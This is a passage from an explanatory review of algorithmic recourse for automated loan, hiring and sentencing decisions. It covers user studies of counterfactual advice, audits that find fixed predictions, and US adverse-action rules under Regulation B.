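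Tominaga and colleagues also asked participants which changes they personally could not make. Only 72 of the 1,810 ratings were for plans that included such a change, although some plans called for an ordinary employee to become company president. People may have fewer absolute limits than Budde and colleagues simulated. They may also call a change possible without expecting to make it.

### Advice that does not fit the circumstances

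Upadhyay and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation omits something important about a person's life. Participants acted as career counsellors for invented students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and every further course in a skill added a star. Participants had to choose up to four courses that would get the student accepted next time, in as few semesters as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful one-semester plan, 5 cents for two semesters and 1 cent for three.

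The decision model took skills as input, but not the course timetable. In some tasks, a student who took the courses in the explanation would be ready after two semesters. In others, those courses took three, although a different selection would have taken two. Participants saw either a counterfactual or a short list of the skills that had counted most, similar to the principal reasons in credit law.

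Counterfactuals and lists of reasons led to similar rates of acceptance, but when the timetable conflicted with the explanation, participants with counterfactuals chose slower plans. Most of them concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with a list of reasons more often also considered speed. A counterfactual gives a person one route, which is tempting to follow even when a quicker one exists. Participants with a list had to work out their own route while looking at the timetable.

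Participants liked the lists of reasons least in every experiment, so asking people which explanation they prefer is not a good way to find out which helps them most. The students were imaginary and the participants knew the whole timetable, whereas someone refused a loan may have only a vague idea of their options. Still, the experiment tests the right kind of case, because a lender almost never knows everything that affects what its applicants can do.

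### What people prefer and understand

Most of the other studies measured preferences. In *GAM Coach* (2023), which introduces an interactive tool for exploring changes, 33 of 41 participants chose plans that reflected preferences they had entered, and the other eight chose the default plans. Participants tended to like plans that felt realistic and controllable, required only a few small changes, and would benefit them beyond the loan. This is good evidence that people will customise advice when given the chance, at least in a hypothetical loan application.

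In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators read the records and preferences of 100 synthetic people and chose the advice they would follow in each person's place. By majority vote, they preferred a method that allows for uncertainty about people's costs in 57% of cases, preferred Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%, and had no preference in the rest. The annotators judged the advice against preferences written down for them, and real applicants may not have such clear preferences.

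*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) sets out seven questions for rating how far people can act on an explanation. In examples about credit and about employees leaving their jobs, participants rated "directive" explanations, which contain explicit steps, higher than counterfactuals. This supports the case for naming actions as well as values. But a high rating does not establish that the steps would work, and people can misjudge which explanations help them. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants believed that explanations based on Shapley values, the kind of attribution SHAP produces, helped them to act, although tests found no significant benefit. Counterfactuals did help them to act, but may have made them worse than people who received no explanation at predicting other decisions. The study suggests that they concentrated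 on the features they could change and neglected the rest.

People also want to know why they were given particular advice. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how the type and presentation of counterfactuals affect lay people's understanding. Their qualitative analysis found an unmet need for a justification of the explanation itself. A woman told to earn more might ask why the lender chose income, and the answer would often be that raising her income happened to be the smallest change on the lender's scale.

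None of these studies followed refused applicants who acted on the advice and then applied again. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) says that even a realistic test is hard to arrange, because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. Barocas and colleagues suggest learning from people already in that position, and mention work by Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh on how people deal with such decisions day to day. The studies can show what people find convincing or say they would do, but finding out how many succeed would require following applicants over time.

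### Who has the time and money to act

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano gave recourse a moral foundation in 2020. According to Ji (2026) in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, they treat recourse as a "modally robust good", which a person has only if she could reverse unfavourable decisions across the range of circumstances she might face. An applicant who gets a loan because a friendly clerk overlooks a rule does not have recourse in this sense, since another clerk would have refused her and she could have done nothing about it.

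Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suspect that disadvantaged people need recourse most often, yet have the least time, energy, money and social connections to use it. Suppose two applicants have the same bank balance and each need another $3,000. One has $500 left over every month and can apply again in six months, while the other has $50 left over and needs five years. An ordinary cost function rates the change as equally difficult for both because their balances must rise by the same amount.

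Advice can also combine changes that a person could make separately but not together, such as working longer hours and finishing a degree. If she fails to do both, others may blame her because the lender told her what to do. Budde and colleagues worry that recourse can in this way make a shortage of options look like a personal failing. People may also blame themselves without prompting from others, as did the participant who concluded "I'm not enough."

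One way to share the burden is to combine recourse with help from governments or other third parties, as Budde and colleagues suggest. For the applicant with the children, this could be subsidised childcare, which would make the extra shifts possible. Such help uses public money and so needs political support. It would also give people a reason to exaggerate what they cannot do.

### Other aims in life

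Even someone with time and money may have good reasons to ignore the advice. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who is considering a new job for its better health insurance. If a lender tells him he needs more years with his current employer, he probably won't stay for that reason, and probably shouldn't. Another applicant might qualify most easily by changing several minor features, but prefer the harder step of raising her income because the money would improve the rest of her life too. The participants in the GAM Coach study who favoured plans with wider benefits seem to have reasoned similarly.

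An explanation may tell a person how to get a loan she doesn't want. Barocas and colleagues imagine a borrower who will accept credit only at a low interest rate. A lender tells her that a higher income would get her a loan, without mentioning that the rate would be high. Qualifying for a low rate might have required reducing her debt instead, so she could spend a year on the wrong change. Somebody has to choose which loan the explanation refers to, and a lender is free to choose the most profitable one.

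### The autonomy paradox

To give advice that fits a person's life, a lender would need to know about her health, her family, her plans for further education and much else. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. Explanations are meant to restore some control to the person, but the lender has to either guess what is good for her or intrude on her privacy to learn more. If lenders gathered some of this information from social media, people would have a reason to hide or change their friendships to protect their credit, which would damage those friendships.

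Giving up private information does not always reduce a person's autonomy. Barocas and colleagues compare the lender with a lawyer, whose clients reveal a great deal and hand over important decisions. But lawyers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interests, and lenders generally have no such duty to applicants. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering one for institutions that explain their decisions. Such a duty would at least make it harder to defend advice that steers a borrower towards an expensive loan.

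### Several options, interactive tools and asking first

A lender could avoid the need for private information by offering several counterfactuals and letting the applicant choose. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this with two counterfactuals. Participants got more students accepted than they did with a list of reasons, but their plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. A second option helps only if it suits the person. Offering more options would make a suitable one more likely, but it would also reveal more of the model, which lenders tend to resist.

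An interactive tool lets applicants explore options using everything they know about their own lives, without telling the lender any of it, as long as the tool does not record what they try. But they have to make sense of the results themselves. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that participants in the GAM Coach study liked asking what-if questions but were sometimes confused by counterintuitive plans. It proposes guiding people through a series of questions about their preferences instead.

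Several methods ask for such preferences. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) lets people score features, rank them or set bounds on how far each may change. PEAR, the 2022 method mentioned above, uses a handful of questions to learn how hard each change is for a person. In experiments, its advice worked more often and took less effort to carry out than advice from methods that treat everyone alike. Asking first is the best of these replies to the paradox because the lender does not need to know why a change is impossible. The applicant with the children does not have to mention her family when she says that her income cannot rise.

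She does lose some precision. She may be unable to take on extra shifts but able to accept a better-paid job with the same hours, and a form with only an "income" field doesn't let her say so. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can always articulate the limits that matter. Budde and colleagues cite research by Koh and others, in which assigning priorities took participants more mental effort, while ruling out changes or setting ranges made them less frustrated. But these easier tasks produce hard limits, which in the simulations removed far more options than rankings did.

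Answering questions also takes the person time and effort. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, treat privacy, time and the expertise needed to gather information as burdens that an applicant bears before receiving any advice. Being asked may still be valuable in itself. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, propose that people affected by AI decisions primarily need explanations they can act on. According to Budde and colleagues, later work by Uth and others found that people were more satisfied when they could express preferences. The same work found that advice following those preferences did not consistently improve people's reactions, so a lender could make applicants more satisfied by asking for their preferences and then largely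 ignoring them.

Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, since false answers would only get them unsuitable advice. That assumption holds if the lender uses the answers for nothing else. An applicant who admits that her income cannot rise has also told the lender that she may struggle if her expenses rise, and the lender might use this against her when she applies again. She has good reason to keep quiet unless the law or an independent adviser protects what she discloses.

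### Whether the goal is the person's own

All these methods assume that the person wants a particular decision and try to find a better route to it. Ji objects that recourse begins too late, once someone has fixed the target, such as a loan, a job or a place at a university. Ji argues that before asking how a person can reach an outcome that a system defines, we should ask how that outcome came to seem worth pursuing and whether the person can still question it.

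Ji's example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while the same technology is reducing the simple programming work that beginners used to do. The student has real options, but AI affects both how attractive this choice looks and what it will lead to. Ji calls this the illusion of opting and thinks it matters most for disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted advisers and are less able to recover from a bad choice.

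The objection is weak against advice about an ordinary car loan, since most applicants wanted the car before they met the lender. It is stronger when the advice would take years to follow. Suppose an employer's software recommends a three-year degree to a rejected candidate. Even if she rates the degree as feasible or easy for her, and the advice is correct about the employer's rule, she may not want that career after three years of preparing for it. Ji asks that such systems state the limits of prediction, take account of people's different circumstances, and acknowledge and repair what people gave up when a recommended path fails. An employer could meet the first request by presenting the degree as one condition for one job rather than as a plan for her future.

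Applicants can also reject the goal once they see what it would require. One participant in Tominaga and colleagues' study received a plan with 11 changes, including a doctorate, at least five years in management and a side job. The participant answered, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan".

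## People whose outcome no action can change

Some refused applicants have no route to approval, even if they could spend unlimited time and money on it. A model gives someone a fixed prediction when no permitted action would change its decision about her. To test for this, Kothari and colleagues use the reachable set, which contains every combination of feature values she could attain, including the one she has now:

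$$R_A(x) = \{\, x + a : a \in A(x) \,\}.$$

As before, *x* is her record and *A*(*x*) is her action set. If the model refuses every record in the reachable set, her prediction is fixed. If it approves even one, she has recourse, though it may be very hard to use.

### An accurate model that leaves 42 people without a route

Kothari and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender with data on 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are 60 or over. Both can only change from no to yes, since nobody can undo an application or get younger.

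| Applied before | 60 or over | Repaid | Defaulted | Most accurate decision | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve | All four |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve | This one and yes/yes |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve | This one and yes/yes |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse | Only this one |

The most accurate model predicts the majority outcome in each row. It makes 48 mistakes, while approving everyone would result in 60. But it refuses all 42 people in the last row, 15 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in that row can move to another.

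The exclusion can also perpetuate itself, because a lender has to lend to people to find out whether they repay. A lender that uses this model will get no new evidence about anyone in the last row, so it cannot discover that some of its refusals are mistakes. Kothari and colleagues connect such effects with the 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, whose creditworthiness lenders do not know.

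A prediction can be fixed even for someone who can change her record. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe a hypothetical lender that considers whether applicants are 60 or over and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. Among younger people, 30 of the 40 with such savings repaid, but only 10 of the 50 without them did. Among older people, most defaulted with or without such savings, so the most accurate model refuses them all. An older applicant who increased her savings to 60,000 would still be refused.

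### Proving that no route exists

A program that searches for advice can stop as soon as it finds an action that works. To show that a prediction is fixed, it has to rule out every permitted action. Kothari and colleagues call this task recourse verification, and it has three possible answers:

- **Yes:** the program has found a permitted action that leads to approval.
- **No:** the program has shown that the model refuses every reachable record.
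- **Undecided:** the program has found no action that works, but has not ruled them all out.

Most programs that search for advice cannot prove that no action would change a person's outcome. Some consider only records already in the data, so they miss attainable records that aren't there. Others generate many changes and then discard the impossible ones, which may leave nothing even though a workable change exists. Testing one feature at a time can also miss workable changes. In a home-equity credit dataset, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun found that 36.8% of the people refused by a logistic regression could get approval only by changing two or more features together.

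When DiCE finds nothing, its error message suggests trying different parameters. The user cannot tell whether no action can change the applicant's outcome, the search was too limited or the software has a bug.

Kothari and colleagues' program lists the whole reachable set instead:

1. It starts the list with the person's current record.
2. It asks an optimisation solver for the smallest permitted change that it has not yet used.
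3. It adds the resulting record to the list and forbids the solver to return that change again.
4. It repeats these steps until the solver proves that no permitted change is left.

The list grows quickly with the number of features, so the program first splits the features into groups with no constraints between them. Suppose an applicant can reach 8 combinations of age and years at her address, 3 states of her current account (none, overdrawn or in credit) and 3 states of her savings account, and can have a guarantor or not. The solver only has to find 8 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16 partial records, which combine to give all 8 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 complete records. The auditor then runs the model on the complete records and can stop at the first approval.

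The list does not depend on the decision model, so an auditor can reuse it for every model a lender is considering. If the full list would take too long to compute, a partial list can still produce a "yes", but if it doesn't, the answer is "undecided".

Past data can sometimes guarantee recourse without running the model on any reachable record. Suppose that *n*⁺ people in the data repaid, and that *k* of them have records this applicant could attain. If the model refuses fewer than *k* of the people who repaid, it must approve at least one of those *k*, and the applicant can attain that person's record. She therefore has recourse whenever

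$$\mathrm{FNR}(f) < \frac{k}{n^{+}},$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who repaid that the model refuses.

In the example with 150 borrowers, 90 repaid. Someone under 60 who has applied before can attain the records of 40 of them, so any model that refuses fewer than 44% of the people who repaid gives her recourse. For someone in the last row, the number of attainable records, *k*, is 15, and the limit is 16.7%. The most accurate model refuses exactly those 15 people, so its refusal rate among people who repaid equals the limit and the guarantee does not apply.

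### An audit of three credit datasets

Kothari and colleagues applied their method to three public datasets and three types of model. Besides logistic regression, they used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, and random forests, which average many separate trees. The table shows the share of refused people with fixed predictions. The number in brackets is a measure of accuracy called AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one:

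| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, from the scoring company FICO (5,842 people) | 22.2% (0.788) | 22.3% (0.788) | 31.3% (0.785) |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% (0.760) | 7.1% (0.761) | 28.6% (0.794) |
| Financial distress (120,268 people) | 15.6% (0.844) | 16.5% (0.844) | 0.2% (0.793) |

The researchers used the same reachable sets for every model, so differences within a row come entirely from which inputs each model approves or refuses.

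They also tested how well two existing programs, DiCE and the one by Ustun and colleagues, detected these cases. Depending on the program, dataset and model, between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people received advice that broke a constraint. On the home-equity data with logistic regression, Ustun and colleagues' program returned a change for 85.9% of refused people, although only 77.8% had any route to approval. At least 8.1% therefore received advice when no action could have got them approved.

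That result used constraints on which direction each feature could move. Without them, the program returned a change for 99.9%, so an auditor relying on it would have concluded that almost everyone had recourse. Fixed predictions are easy to overlook because they often appear only when the analyst includes the constraints that link several features.

DiCE also found no route for 42.7% of the people whom XGBoost refused on the home-equity data, although about half of them had one. This failure does less harm than impossible advice because the user can see that the search failed. An applicant given impossible advice may discover that it is impossible only after trying to follow it.

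### Why more people may be excluded

The audit included only constraints that apply to everyone. Real applicants have further limits, such as a mother who cannot work longer hours. These limits can only reduce the changes a person can make, so anyone who had no way to change their outcome in the audit has none in practice. Some people who appeared to have a way may not have one either.

The audit also counts a route no matter how difficult it is. For example, on the financial-distress data it allows a person's monthly income to rise from below 3,000 to above 10,000. The percentages are therefore lower bounds on the share of these refused people who are excluded in practice. Kothari and colleagues recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

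This assumes the general constraints are correct. The apparent mistake about debt ratios described earlier could have inflated the figures for the financial-distress data.

### One old default

Some fixed predictions result from routine choices in building a model. In Ustun and colleagues' experiment with data on 30,000 people, the setting that makes a model use fewer features not only made recourse harder, as described earlier, but also took it away from some people. The technique, called ℓ₁ regularisation, chooses the weights *w* by solving

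$$\min_{w} \ \mathrm{loss}(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| .$$

The loss measures how badly the model fits the data. A larger λ penalizes weights more heavily, so more of them shrink to zero and the model stops using those features. Every refused person had recourse when the penalty was small, but some had none when it was larger. A lender that chose the model with the lowest error could have left some people without recourse for a negligible gain in accuracy.

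A constructed rule shows how this can happen. All three features are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{large recent payment} + 2 \times \text{low spending} - 3 \times \text{ever defaulted}, \qquad \text{approve if } \text{score} \ge 1.$$

Someone who once defaulted can still be approved if she makes a large recent payment and keeps her spending low, which gives her a score of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If a stronger regularization penalty removes low spending from the rule and the other weights stay the same, her best possible score is 2 − 3 = −1, so she is denied whatever she does. Someone who never defaulted needs only a large recent payment to be approved.

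Ustun and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the real data by running the audit twice, once with a suspect feature held fixed and once with it free to change. By comparing the two audits, they traced the missing recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They propose replacing it with one for whether the person has *recently* defaulted, which returns to "no" after enough time. Under the constructed rule, the woman could then get the loan once her default was no longer recent, if she also made a large payment.

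They report no accuracy figure for a model with the new feature, and an old default may still help predict a new one. But rules in some industries require lenders or others to disregard old information. The same kind of audit could show how many people such a rule would help.

Ustun and colleagues also prove when a model that weights and adds features gives everyone recourse. One sufficient condition is that people can change all the features freely and the model approves some records, because anyone refused could then change their features to match an approved record. Another is that at least one feature can change without limit. This condition is less reassuring, because a model that meets it could still require an income of $1 million. When every feature has a limit, a single unchangeable feature can outweigh all the others, as the old default does in the constructed rule.

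### People who are not in the data

An audit of existing records can miss future applicants whose predictions are fixed. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025), Lawless, Weng and colleagues look for regions of possible records in which every prediction is fixed. They describe each region by a range of values for every feature, so a region might be men aged 21 to 25 with any criminal history.

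The method relies on Farkas' lemma, a result in mathematics about sets of linear inequalities. If no values satisfy all the inequalities, one can always prove this by multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up to get a contradiction. Take the constructed rule without low spending, and let *p* be 1 for a large recent payment. For anyone who has ever defaulted, approval requires 2*p* − 3 ≥ 1, which is the same as −2*p* ≤ −4. But *p* is at most 1. Adding half of the first inequality to the second gives

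$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2p) + p \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}(-4) + 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 0 \le -1.$$

This single contradiction shows that everyone who has ever defaulted has a fixed prediction, including people the lender has never seen. Lawless and colleagues' program searches for the largest region and its contradiction together. The lemma allows fractional values, such as half a guarantor, but the researchers prove that this doesn't change the answer for many common constraints.

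The researchers divided possible applicants into groups with the same immutable features and compared their method with an ordinary audit, which checks only the people in the training data. On the home-equity data, the ordinary audit found no fixed predictions in 91.6% of the 155 groups, but the new method could guarantee recourse for every possible member in only 54.2%. In the 37.4% of groups that make up the difference, the ordinary audit missed possible people who had no recourse.

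Possible people may never apply, though. When the researchers checked the groups against separate test data, only 1.9% of the groups contained a real person whom the ordinary audit had missed. A lender that serves millions would meet more such people, but some of the possible records may not describe anyone.

The method needs the model and a description of the possible records, but no personal data. Lawless and colleagues could therefore audit a scoring system that Pennsylvania publishes for use in sentencing. It adds up points for 37 features, and a total below 5 means low risk. They treated age and gender as fixed but allowed every part of a defendant's criminal history to change. The program found two groups defined only by age and gender whose members could never count as low risk. According to Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, nobody had noticed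 this problem despite periodic third-party audits of the score.

The method works only for models that weight and add features, and the regions are not always easy to describe. On each of the three datasets in their main tests, Lawless and colleagues found at least 100 regions with fixed predictions, too many for a developer to realistically correct one at a time.

### Features with too many values to list

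A program cannot list every reachable record if a feature such as income can take any value in a range. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon and colleagues draw random samples from the reachable set instead. If at least a share τ of the permitted changes led to approval, the chance that *n* random changes would all fail would be at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. To keep this chance below α, an auditor needs

$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log (1 - \tau)} .$$

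With τ at 1% and α at 5%, the auditor needs 299 samples. If all 299 fail, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the permitted changes would work.

Even if no sampled record leads to approval, one outside the sample might. If only one of the 144 records in the earlier example led to approval, about 0.7% of them would work, and a correct test could class the applicant's prediction as fixed even though she has a definite way to get approved. However, sampling can include uncertain side effects that a full list cannot, such as how much a person's savings will grow after a raise.

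Cheon and colleagues used this test on records of 29,400 defendants from New York State, with a model that predicted whether they would be arrested again within three years. The hypothetical changes could lower a defendant's prior arrests to zero and increase their participation in programmes. Of the people predicted to be arrested again, 17.3% still had fixed predictions, meaning that the test put the share of helpful changes below 1%.

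The researchers relaxed one constraint at a time to see which ones kept the predictions fixed. Defendants can't choose to erase an arrest, so this tests what the model relies on. Relaxing the constraints on age at release and on a feature recording drug abuse had the largest effects, so clearing these defendants' criminal histories would have made little or no difference to their predictions.

### Changing the model

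The easiest remedy is to choose a different model. On the home-equity data, Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model was about as accurate as their random forest, but the share of refused people with fixed predictions was 9 percentage points lower. They suggest switching models in such cases, or tuning a model with the share of fixed predictions in mind.

The choice of model type depends on the particular model trained. When Cheon, Friedler and Ustun repeated the audit on the same dataset, they got the same figures for logistic regression and the random forest, but 53.1% for XGBoost instead of 22.3%. On their figures, switching to XGBoost would have excluded many more people. A lender therefore cannot assume that one type of model is better in general, and has to audit the version it will use and repeat the audit after each retraining.

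On the other two datasets, choosing a model with fewer fixed predictions meant accepting a lower AUC. On the German data, the random forest had the highest AUC but also by far the most fixed predictions. On the financial-distress data, it had almost no fixed predictions, but its AUC was 0.05 lower than that of the other two models.

A lender can also remove the feature that causes the problem. In the example with 150 borrowers, suppose the lender stops using age. Of the people who have applied before, 40 repaid and 39 defaulted, so the most accurate model now approves everyone. This helps the 15 people who would have repaid, but the lender also lends to the 27 who default, and its total mistakes rise from 48 to 60. Some of those 27 may be worse off with a loan they cannot repay.

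Adding a feature may be better. If the older applicants defaulted because their income fell when they retired, the lender could ask about pension income. The 15 reliable borrowers might then be able to show they can repay.

Any target for limiting fixed predictions also needs a check on the routes to approval. A person counts as having recourse if the model would approve just one record they can reach, so a lender could meet the target with routes that hardly anyone would take, or with perverse ones such as paying a bill late. Measuring the difficulty of the easiest route, as Ustun and colleagues do, would expose the first problem but not necessarily the second.

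### When a fixed prediction is useful

On a social network that uses a model to detect automated accounts, or bots, the operator does not want a bot to escape by posting more often. Cheon and colleagues tested this with data on Twitter accounts in *Responsiveness Verification*. They compared several ways of choosing a model:

| How they chose the model | Predictions a bot could manipulate | AUC |
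|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, ignoring manipulation | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Only features that accounts cannot change | 0% | 0.570 |
| Highest accuracy among models that passed a simplified test | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Highest accuracy among models that passed a full test | 9.9% | 0.727 |

A model that used only immutable features gave fixed predictions but did little better than guessing, which would score 0.5. The full test found a much better compromise, though only 76 of the 901 candidate models passed it. The simplified test ignored some of the links between features and wrongly showed that its chosen model could not be manipulated. An analyst who forgets constraints can therefore miss a security problem as easily as an exclusion.

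Lenders face manipulation too, and nobody can fake a change in an immutable feature to get a loan. Such a feature may also be a good predictor. Ustun and colleagues accept both as reasons to keep immutable features in a model. But a refused borrower, unlike a bot, usually has a legitimate interest in changing the decision, and most ways of doing so are not fraud.

Kothari and colleagues argue that access to jobs, credit and basic health insurance is worth protecting even if this makes models somewhat less accurate. Ustun and colleagues want models to provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, as in lending and hiring, and in the allocation of social services. In criminal justice, they ask only for the narrower protection described earlier, for defendants who clear their criminal history, rather than a universal right to recourse.

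In medicine, accuracy and access can both matter when the person has little control over the outcome. Lawless and colleagues cite a model for allocating livers in the United Kingdom that, they report, ruled out all young patients, however ill they were. A patient should not have to act to deserve a transplant, and it would be absurd to reward her for becoming more ill. But illness should count most in the decision, so the model is faulty if no degree of illness can change its result. Here the audit can find a mistake in the model, even though nobody would use its results as advice.

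## Whether legally required reasons tell people what to do

Advice can't help a person who can do nothing to change a lender's refusal, but knowing the reasons for the refusal may. She may be able to complain if the lender held her age against her, and she can ask it to correct the record if it counted a debt she never had. Laws on credit and automated decisions mostly entitle people to reasons. Whether those reasons also help someone get a different decision next time depends on how the lender chooses them.

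### Contesting a decision and planning for the next one

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who contests a decision suspects that the lender's rule is improper or that the lender applied it to the wrong facts. Information supports contesting if the person can use it as a basis for demanding that the lender revoke its decision. It has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong. Recourse is about a future decision, and someone who asks for advice on it accepts the lender's rule and wants to satisfy it.

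Contesting a decision and advising people what to change usually call for different features. To contest a decision, people need to know about features the lender should not have used, such as race or sex, which they can seldom change. Advice is useful only if it names features they can change. Huang and Grote conclude that nobody should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

A constructed example shows what can go wrong. Take the earlier rule that adds income to time in the job, and suppose the lender also subtracts 20 points from anyone aged 62 or over:

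$$\text{score} = \text{income in thousands} + 4 \times \text{years employed} - 20 \times \text{aged 62 or over}, \qquad \text{approve if } \text{score} \ge 70.$$

| Applicant | Income | Years employed | Score | Score with 10 more in income | Score if under 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Aged 40 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

A search limited to changeable features can give both applicants the same advice, to earn $10,000 more. The advice is correct for both, but the older applicant would have passed by 10 points if she had been younger. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a statistically sound scoring system use age but prohibits counting it against anyone aged 62 or over. So she has a legal complaint, and the advice gives her no reason to suspect it.

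If a lender gave an applicant only her age as the reason for refusing her a loan, she could complain, but she would not learn that a raise would get her the loan in the meantime.

Sometimes a person needs more than a counterfactual to make a complaint. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that the disorder lowered his result and was not relevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it had not affected his performance. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual and have no such reports, so the employer can't tell from its own data which counterfactual a person needs.

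Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations of changes to check, and five give 31.

### Whether understanding should come first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that people should always receive an explanation meant to help them understand the decision, and that such an explanation is ethically preferable to advice. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Age was the biggest factor in the decision. If the bank mentions only debt and income, it conceals its main reason and makes the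 refusal look like the applicant's responsibility.

They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next home, but it would be absurd to offer it as the explanation.

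A complex model can have thousands of true counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search for one that hides bias. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, by analogy with researchers who adjust an analysis until it gives a significant result. A preference for actionable counterfactuals makes the problem worse because it gives the company a respectable reason to discard counterfactuals that reveal bias. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers state in advance how they will choose explanations and keep to that method even when someone dislikes the result.

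The best defence of recourse is that it helps people plan their lives. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, as summarised by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, value recourse because someone who knows how to reverse a decision can make other plans that depend on reversing it. If a refusal is lawful and the record is correct, a complaint will probably fail, and advice is the only part of an explanation that could help the applicant get the loan. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that it also helps to know which possibilities are closed. It does, but the 65-year-old could know exactly how much age counted and still not know that owing $50,000 less and earning $20,000 a year more would together be enough.

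Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not object to advice, which narrows the disagreement. They would let the bank give both reasons and advice, but would call the advice a recommendation instead of an explanation. If the law can require only one, there is a good case for requiring reasons, because an applicant can get general advice about credit from many people, but only the lender can tell her why it refused her.

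Knowing the main reason for a decision may still not tell a person whether she can contest it. Suppose the lender's penalty for age is 5 points instead of 20, and a 65-year-old earns $45,000 and has been in her job for seven years. Her score is 45 + 28 − 5 = 68, and the lender refuses her. Most people would say that her low income was the main reason, but without the penalty she would have scored 73 and been approved. Huang and Grote raise this objection to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. They argue that if a different race would have changed the decision with everything else the same, a person should be able to contest it, whether or not race was the primary reason.

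Huang and Grote would let people query the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the kind of decision involved. The older applicant could then ask what would have happened if she were 40. The number of questions would have to be limited, since someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable.

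### What United States law requires

Regulation B details the right to specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

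The CFPB's official interpretation requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scoring system cannot leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit; the interpretation's example is "age of automobile". If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as the applicant being a minor, the lender must name that fact. The lender must therefore list an immutable feature whenever it was a principal reason, which helps people contest decisions.

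The same interpretation lets a lender omit how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender also doesn't have to state in which direction or by how much the factor would need to change, or whether the applicant could change it. United States law therefore does not require actionable advice, even though one of its purposes was to help people improve their credit.

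The CFPB had tried to make the reasons more precise, stating in circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the next year, the CFPB (2024) added that a lender may not just tick the closest item on a sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. Knowing that her profession was the problem would help her whether she wanted to complain or to qualify. But neither circular required lenders to explain what an applicant should change.

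The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. The CFPB described the withdrawals as not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* observes that, in its notice, the agency did not dispute the content of any of the documents. The circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons under the act and the regulation.

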